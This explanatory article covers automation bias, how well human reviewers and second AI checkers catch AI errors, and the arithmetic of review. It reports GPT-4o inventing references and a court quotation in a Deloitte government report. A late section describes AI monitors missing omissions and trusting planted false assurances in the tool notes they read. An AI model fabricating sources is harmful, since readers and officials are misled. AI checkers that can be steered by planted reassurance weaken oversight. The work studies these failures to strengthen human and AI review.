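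US intelligence agencies had sourcing rules long before chatbots. Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires analytic reports to cite their sources and describe what affects the sources' quality and credibility. Directive 203 requires analysts to distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments. A fluent AI draft can blur that distinction in a single sentence. For example, "The general, angered by the cuts, met the minister on Tuesday" might combine a reported meeting with a motive the model added.

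In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte containing invented sources that professional review had missed. The department had paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The book didn't exist, and Rudge found other invented references. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

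Deloitte issued a corrected version in October and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. In the new version, it disclosed that the work had involved OpenAI's GPT-4o, running in the department's own cloud account. That arrangement may well have kept the data safe, but it did not make the references reliable. The corrected reference list had 127 entries, down from 141.

The department maintained that the review's substance and recommendations hadn't changed. That may be true, but Rudge pointed out that the corrected version sometimes replaced one fake reference with several real ones, which suggests that the claims hadn't rested on any particular source. Rudge caught the first error because he knew his colleague's work. A secret report has far fewer readers, and perhaps none of them will know the field that well. Police in England made a similar mistake in an intelligence report,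 which cited a football match that never took place.

People also get references wrong without AI. In March 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the US government, reminded agencies not to enter classified information into AI systems connected to unapproved environments. The notice, ISOO (2026), lists an order on trustworthy AI as Executive Order 13690, which is about flood risk. The correct number is 13960, so somebody probably swapped two digits. Software that looked up every reference would have caught the error, and this kind of checking is one of the safest jobs to give a machine.

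In a classified report, the analyst also can't mark text properly without knowing its source. The executive order requires a list of the source materials, and an invented source has no marking to carry forward. If a model adds that a convoy will leave at dawn and the analyst can't find the source, the sentence might be made up, or it might come from a document the analyst forgot was in the prompt. The analyst has to trace the sentence or delete it before the report goes out.

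## Automation bias: how it arises and how often it occurs

An analyst who checks an AI draft against the original cable can make two kinds of error. Suppose the cable says that a ship will sail on the 9th and that its radar is broken. If the draft says the 6th and the analyst keeps that date, that is an error of commission, which means following a machine's wrong output without checking it or despite evidence against it. If the draft leaves out the broken radar and the analyst doesn't notice, that is an error of omission, which means missing something because the machine didn't flag it. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the screen prompts the analyst to check.

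### The flight-simulator experiments

Psychologists first measured both errors in aviation, where airlines had adopted automation partly to reduce human error. *Automation*, Skitka's report for the US space agency NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student completed eight short flights on a simple simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the plane passed a marked point or a gauge went into the red. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right.

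Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed (41%), while students without it overlooked only 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the map and gauges contradicted them. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

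Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the others. They got about 11 more events right where the aid worked and about six fewer where it failed. The aid failed on 12% of events. If students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, their advantage would have disappeared at a failure rate of about 20%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the high error rates but not the better overall score.

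Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running.

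Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that hadn't been there. An agency investigating a bad decision therefore can't rely on a reviewer's sincere statement that they checked the evidence.

### Why people accept wrong output

Checking a machine takes effort, and skipping the check usually does no harm if the machine is usually right. Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts. However, students with the aid found the task just as difficult as the others did, and they followed the moving target no better, so any effort they may have saved on the gauges didn't improve the rest of their work.

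In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how effort affects people's checking of AI output, using 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and had to decide whether the figure given with each table was right. An AI had supposedly extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them. Half of the workers also had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one.

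The extra work made people reject fewer figures, so they let more wrong ones through but also left more of the right ones alone. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for workers' characteristics.

Another proposed cause is the belief that the machine's judgement is better than one's own. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those who liked AI more missed more errors and were less accurate, while sceptics more often changed figures that were already right. Beck and colleagues couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics, such as general caution, may explain part of the difference.

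People can follow an automated aid's wrong instructions even when they underestimate its accuracy. The students in the simulator thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. They may have doubted themselves. A pilot who hasn't been watching the instruments closely may assume that the computer has detected something they missed.

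*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) contrasts two explanations for the bias, mental shortcuts and excessive trust. The difference matters for an agency's staff training. A warning that AI makes mistakes may help someone who thinks it is infallible, but the students had already heard such a warning and remembered it.

Divided attention is a third possible cause. The joystick task needed constant attention, but students who did the same task without the aid still missed only 3% of the test events. Doing several tasks at once therefore seems to do more harm when a machine helps with one of them, because people neglect that task first. Failures of attention can also be hard to observe. Some people never look at the contrary evidence, some see it and discount it, and others look directly at it without taking it in.

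People may also feel less responsible when they share a task. For instance, they clap less loudly in a group than alone. They may treat a computer as another group member. Researchers have found both kinds of error in two-person crews, so adding a second reviewer doesn't fully prevent them.

Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

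### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias in a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the wings and tail of planes in pictures whether each plane belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the plane hidden.

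After each answer, participants usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their answer or change it. In some rounds they got no advice and couldn't change their answer.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

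The curve is weak evidence of automation bias because switching is the right choice when the advice is correct. Participants also had good reason to want help, since on average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing at random. The expert end of the curve is uncertain because only 25 participants correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

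In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covered AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the plane to identify it.

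Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the analysed trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages are low partly because the advice was correct in about half of the trials. Nobody could switch to a wrong recommendation that matched their first answer, either. The same mistakes therefore give very different rates depending on which trials count:

| Trials counted | Cadets | Public |
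|---|---|---|
| All analysed trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Only trials with wrong advice, adjusted for differences between participants | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Only trials with wrong advice after a right first answer (rough estimate) | 11% | 35% |

The last row assumes that people's first answers were right as often as in practice (77% of the time for cadets and 52% for the public). It comes closest to what most people mean by automation bias because it counts only people who gave up a right answer.

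The cadets were clearly less likely to make this error, but the experiment can't show why. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits their training. That is plausible, since West Point teaches cadets about AI, but the training wasn't randomly assigned. The cadets also volunteered for the survey and were better at recognising the planes. The 8.3% and 18.2% figures are adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

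Timing also weakens the comparison, because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that ordinary people's understanding of AI hadn't changed enough to matter, but testing a new public sample would have been much more convincing. The cadets also don't represent the whole military. Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

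The experiment also didn't test errors of omission. When participants received no advice, they had no chance to change their answer, so Kahn and colleagues couldn't tell whether the lack of advice made them less watchful. An officer who follows few wrong recommendations might still miss an aircraft that the software fails to report.

The cadets responded more sensibly to information about testing. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested, while the matched public sample switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right in this experiment, but a well-tested system usually deserves more trust in practice.

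### Pathologists and doctors

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again, this time seeing an AI's estimates. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert had been right alone but was wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29 cases, the AI helped an expert correct a mistake. Average accuracy still improved with the AI, because many estimates moved closer to the truth without crossing the threshold.

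Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more frequent. There were 19 among the 280 estimates with a countdown and 19 among the 280 without one. But the average error in these cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points. Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the AI. If I is the expert's first estimate, A the AI's and F the final one, then:

Reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

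An expert who first estimated 40%, saw an AI estimate of 20% and settled on 30% would have a reliance score of 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

The 7% figure may overstate or understate automation bias. Some experts would have changed their minds after two weeks anyway, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how many. But the 560 estimates also include many where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so the rate is higher among cases where a correct expert received bad advice.

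Wrong advice from a language model can also mislead doctors who have had AI training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

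Doctors who received the altered advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors would be about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

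Part of that gap may come from losing good advice, because the comparison group had ChatGPT's unaltered answers. To show that bad advice does harm, researchers need to compare it with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports this comparison in a simulation with 223 health professionals. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy well below its unaided level, while correct advice greatly improved it.

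Doctors have also followed bad automated advice outside such tests. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10% of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs.

### Why the rates differ between studies

No single percentage describes how often automation bias occurs. The experiments differ in what they count, how often the machine is wrong and whether people form their own opinion first:

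| Experiment | How often the machine was wrong | Own answer first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a simulator (Skitka) | 6% of instructions | No | Followed 65% of wrong instructions |
| Aircraft identification (Kahn and colleagues) | About half of the trials | Yes, immediately before | Cadets followed 8.3% of wrong advice; the public followed 18.2% |
| Pathology (Rosbach and colleagues) | Large errors on about half of the images | Yes, two weeks before | Harmful changes in 7% of all estimates |

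People who have already given their own answer have a reason to question a machine's answer when it differs. The students in the simulator had not answered first, which may help explain why they followed so many wrong instructions. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from answering first.

Some mistakes are harder to recognise than others. In the emissions experiment, workers caught 82% of figures with a misspelled or invented number and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what counted as a valid value. Many workers probably didn't understand the rules well enough to spot these errors, with or without AI. Beck and colleagues had no group working without AI suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the missed errors came from automation bias.

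Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was AI advice. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

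The ten correct suggestions were there to make the system seem credible. A consistently accurate machine can make people less careful, because they keep checking and finding no errors. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with "constantly highly accurate" systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. At one critical error per 1,000 sentences, for example, most 500-sentence translations contain none, so an analyst who checks them carefully for a few weeks might reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time.

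Early success doesn't always have this effect. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions all correct or all incorrect, with no meaningful difference in how people judged the next seven. Three examples may have been too few to change their opinion of AI. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers didn't help, though it was only £0.75.

A more accurate machine can lead to fewer mistakes overall even if people accept a larger share of its errors. If people accept 40% of errors from a machine that is wrong 10% of the time, 4% of the final answers will be wrong because of it. If they accept 90% of errors from a machine that is wrong 1% of the time, only 0.9% will be. But the remaining mistakes are harder to find, and one wrong name could send police to the wrong house.

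### When people reject good advice

Algorithm aversion leads to the opposite mistake, relying on software too little. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people became more averse to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed humans overall. An analyst who remembers one embarrassing mistranslation may stop using software that would have caught several important messages.

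Kahn and colleagues report that rejecting correct advice was far more common than following wrong advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of their analysed trials, and the public did so in 45.1%. The cadets were less likely than the public to follow wrong advice, but they were no more willing to accept correct advice.

These percentages probably overstate aversion. Kahn and colleagues counted a rejection when the advice was right and the participant didn't switch answers, but participants whose first answer was already right had no reason to switch. The analysis seems to include them. AI advice appeared in four of the nine experimental conditions, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 trials with it (236 × 5 × 4/9). The analysis has 516, so few of the trials where the cadet and the AI agreed could have been removed. Some of the trials counted as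 rejections were therefore probably agreements, and the true rate of aversion could be much lower.

Medicine provides better evidence that people underuse good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 doctors. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

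That model was GPT-4, which is now old, and later results have been more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance. It also describes other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors receive AI training. Training can evidently help doctors use good advice, but the trial in Pakistan shows that it doesn't reliably protect them from bad advice.

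Soldiers may be especially wary of AI when lives are at stake. "Black Box Warfare", a study whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Giving them more of the reasons for a recommendation reduced this aversion.

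That result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically approve whatever a computer recommends. But being cautious about a strike that could kill many civilians is a mistake only if the machine's recommendation was better than the officer's own judgment. People may also behave more carefully in an experiment than on their hundredth decision of a long shift.

Simulator and medical experiments give good reason to take seriously the usual warning that people trust machines too much, but telling everyone to be more sceptical can lead to more mistakes. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right. If its reviewers accept 40% of the wrong answers and reject 2% of the right ones, they make 20 + 19 = 39 mistakes. If a warning then halves the first rate to 20% but doubles the second to 4%, they make 10 + 38 = 48.

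The warning could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, for example if each "yes" authorised an air strike. For most other work, reviewers need help recognising which answers to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 doctors trained in AI, had promising results. Doctors who saw the model's general accuracy and a separate reliability rating for each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only its recommendations.

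## How many AI errors a human reviewer catches

Organisations that use AI for important work usually rely on a person to catch its mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 74% of the 86 deployed AI systems in a study by Pan and colleagues depended mainly on human evaluation. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) warns that putting a human in front of a machine can create "a false sense of security". Whether it does depends largely on the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer catches, which an organisation can measure.

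### The arithmetic of review

A reviewer works like a filter. Suppose an AI produces N outputs, a share e of them contain an error, and the reviewer catches a share d of those errors. Then:

Errors that get through = N × e × (1 − d)

Imagine an agency that has AI summarise 10,000 documents and pays someone to read every summary. It then switches to a better model, and the reviewer may or may not stay as alert as before. The figures are invented:

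| | Old model | Better model, same alertness | Better model, less alertness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Detection rate (d) | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Errors made | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 60 | 12 | 4 |
| Errors that get through | 40 | 8 | 16 |

Fewer errors get through with the new model even if the reviewer's attention slips, but the reviewer then catches 4 errors instead of 60. Most of that drop, from 60 to 12, happens because there are fewer errors to catch. The reviewer still has to read all 10,000 summaries, or 2,500 for each error caught, up from 167.

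Reviewers also introduce errors by changing things that were right. If this reviewer wrongly changes one correct summary in every 1,000, that adds about 10 errors, more than the 4 caught. The same error rate hardly mattered when the reviewer was catching 60.

### Detection rates in practice

Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to handle 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only 25% to 35% of the doctors fixed each error properly, while 13 to 15 of the 20 did not, epocrates reports. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. All but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics.

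Other reviewers do far better. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors that researchers planted in 200 radiology reports.

Errors were common in the transcribed notes, whereas most of the drafts in Biro's study were fine. That could explain part of the gap, but the tasks differed in too many other ways to be sure.

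### Why people miss rare errors

Psychologists have tested the effect of rarity directly, mostly with pictures. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of images and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They measured separately how well people can distinguish targets from non-targets and how much evidence people want before reporting a target. Rarity had no consistent effect on people's ability to tell the two apart, but it made them much more reluctant to report a target. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable difference from novices.

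Some of that reluctance is reasonable. Suppose a reviewer queries 60% of wrong summaries and 5% of sound ones. With the old model's 1% error rate, about one query in nine finds a real error. With the better model, one in 43 does. A reviewer who keeps bothering colleagues about sound summaries will start to let doubtful ones through without a query.

The laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for office work. Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias, and the effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they were right. Office reviewers seldom get such feedback. In some sorting tasks without it, people instead broadened what they counted as a target. A reviewer of very good drafts might similarly start objecting to harmless wording.

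People get worse at noticing infrequent signals the longer they watch for them, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more of a machine's failures when it failed more often, though still fewer than when they did the work by hand. But in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, an experiment with 16 people, the machine's reliability did not affect how much their minds wandered.

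So d is likely to fall as a model improves, but a fall from 60% to 20% is pessimistic. In Wolfe's experiment, detection fell by only about a quarter, from 93% to 70%, when targets became 50 times rarer. The loss could be larger for someone reading their 4,000th summary, and an agency would have to test its own reviewers to find out.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking one output costs c. The chance that the output contains an error and the reviewer catches it is e × d, and catching it avoids a loss of L. Ignoring wrong "corrections", a check pays for itself when:

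e × d × L > c

At e = 0.2%, d = 20% and c = $5, L has to exceed 5 / (0.002 × 0.2), or $12,500, for checking to pay. With the old model and the more alert reviewer, the threshold was about $833. An agency shouldn't apply one average to every document. If 500 of the 10,000 summaries name criminal suspects and a mistake in one would cost $100,000, each $5 check on those is worth $40, compared with 40 cents for a summary where a mistake would cost $1,000.

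The detection rate also depends on how long the reviewer spends. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. If an error is present and takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

d = 1 − exp(−V / κ)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an error that gets through wastes 600 minutes. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong (5 / (600 − 10)). Above that rate, a reviewer who minimises the total time lost spends less time on each draft as the model improves, and about 0.85% of drafts are still wrong after review however good the model is. This reviewer catches 83% of the errors when 5% of drafts are wrong, but only 15% when 1% are wrong, because further checking would take more time than it saved.

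In practice, reviewers have to guess a model's error rate, and guessing too low is worse than guessing too high. If the model is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time, a reviewer who underestimates its error rate tenfold spends about 12 fewer minutes on each draft, but the extra errors turn that saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes.

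Before dropping checks in this example, an organisation would need 352 consecutive error-free drafts to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%. Ordinary review wouldn't be thorough enough to establish that, because a reviewer who misses most errors will report many drafts that contain errors as error-free.

Systems with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's output and 29.6% of the other's.

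### Are people and AI better together?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare very different tasks. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, adding it produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference:

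| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for deciding when to overrule it.

Those experiments ended in mid-2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 results included the AI working alone, and in those, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The estimates from 2024 and 2026 overlap, so they don't show that the shortfall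 has grown. The agents may also have misread some papers, because humans audited only 30 at each stage.

Comparison with the better of the two is a demanding test, because an organisation often doesn't know in advance which is better. A reviewer who slightly lowers average performance but stops one disastrous air strike may also be well worth having. Still, the experiments don't support the common assumption that adding a person always makes a good system safer.

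Dividing the work between people and AI seems more promising than having a person approve everything. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments may explain the result. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a US aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can, so they only monitor the launch.

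### Remedies for missed errors

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance on it. But the reviewer then has to do the whole task, so c rises to the cost of working without AI. That is reasonable for a doctor reading one important scan, but not for someone checking 10,000 summaries.

The evidence conflicts on whether AI explanations help reviewers. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while in the 2026 one they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Liu and Gao cite research that may reconcile these results. In that research, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when they make checking the answer easier than doing the task alone. For example, a link to the exact sentence in the original cable lets the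 reviewer check a claim in seconds, while a paragraph of confident reasoning mostly adds more claims to take on trust.

**Planted errors.** Airports project fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags to train and monitor screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this also helps people find real targets. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 test displays that all contained a T improved detection in the 250 real ones, and false alarms stayed rare.

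The benefit depended on what was planted. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, they got better at finding whichever letter appeared more often in the tests. An agency that plants only wrong dates will train its reviewers to look at dates, and they may miss a wrong name. Planting errors also may not beat other safeguards. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials (planted cases) did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

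Planting errors is the most practical way to measure d, the share of errors a reviewer catches, even if it doesn't improve anyone's attention. If a reviewer catches 10 of 50 planted errors, d is about 20%, and probably between 10% and 34%. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before the documents go out.

Training alone has a poor record of helping reviewers catch errors. It didn't stop the doctors in the Pakistani trial from following bad advice. Professional searchers' extra experience doesn't reliably keep them from missing more targets when targets are rare.

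The case for lighter workloads is mostly indirect. Attention fades over time, so shorter shifts should help, but more time per item may not be enough. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to make people search more carefully, including a forced delay before answering and live eye-tracking that showed them which areas they hadn't looked at.

Paying reviewers more for finding rare errors is a better-supported idea. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets faster and more accurately. Some researchers have also improved detection by falsely telling people that they had missed targets, but if an agency did this, its reviewers would soon ignore its feedback.

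### Using a second AI as the checker

A second AI doesn't get bored, and it costs very little. In the test with 200 radiology reports, GPT-4, which is now an old model, caught 82.7% of the errors at about 3 cents per report, while the fastest human reader cost 42 cents. More recently, in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so some of the systems may have caught errors by flagging nearly everything.

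An AI checker can also increase the share of errors in what the human reviewer reads. Suppose it flags 70% of the wrong summaries and 2.5% of the sound ones. Of the better model's 10,000 summaries, it would flag 14 wrong ones and about 250 sound ones. About one in 19 of those 264 would be wrong, compared with one in 500 of the full set, and a person reading only the flagged summaries could spend much longer on each.

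#### Shared errors

The weakness of this arrangement is that two models often make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same statements. If the models wrongly accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false statements that both accept is:

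p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false statements, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, only 0.5% of false statements will get past both, and the less accurate model will expose 90% of the other's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, 2.1% will get past both, and the less accurate model will expose only 57% of the other's mistakes.

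Buying the checker from a different company helps less than one might expect. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgments, that share rose slightly. Choosing an accurate checker mattered more than choosing an unrelated one. The tests used only open-weight models, and the strongest commercial models may behave differently. However, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

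Adding more checkers brings diminishing returns when their errors are correlated. If n models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges with an average correlation of 0.36, so they were worth about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel still did better than any single judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

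#### Missing information

AI checkers are particularly bad at noticing what a draft leaves out. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave AI judges transcripts of medical consultations and notes containing one known error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling a note with an added or altered fact from a correct one, but 0.50 to 0.63 when the note was missing a fact.

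Rewording the question didn't solve this. Detection improved when the AI listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The best version caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. That detection rate is still low, but the method would suit the analyst whose AI draft left out a ship's broken radar. It would give the model a specific fact to look for, instead of only asking whether anything is missing.

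Fox and colleagues report that the doctors in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may not share this weakness. But they need the source to spot an omission. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that nothing in an AI-drafted legal document shows which precedent it omits, so a lawyer can find the gap only by redoing the research.

#### Trusting reassurance

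AI checkers show something similar to automation bias. Liu and Gao asked eleven model configurations whether code contained security flaws, and gave them notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were deliberately false, either listing a safety check that the code didn't contain (a false assurance) or listing a check as missing when it was there (a false alarm).

False assurances lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it, because the models searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao had it verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually detect them but hadn't checked them before.

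Telling a model to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 64% to 82% at first, but on new code the increase was only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. Checking every claim in a separate step and then showing the model which ones had failed worked better, raising accuracy on unseen code from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which wasn't statistically significant.

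The experiment covered only short pieces of code, but the same risk could plausibly arise in other work. If a translation model ends its translation with "all dates verified against the original", a checking model may skip the dates. The agency should have the dates checked in a separate step before the checking model sees that sentence.

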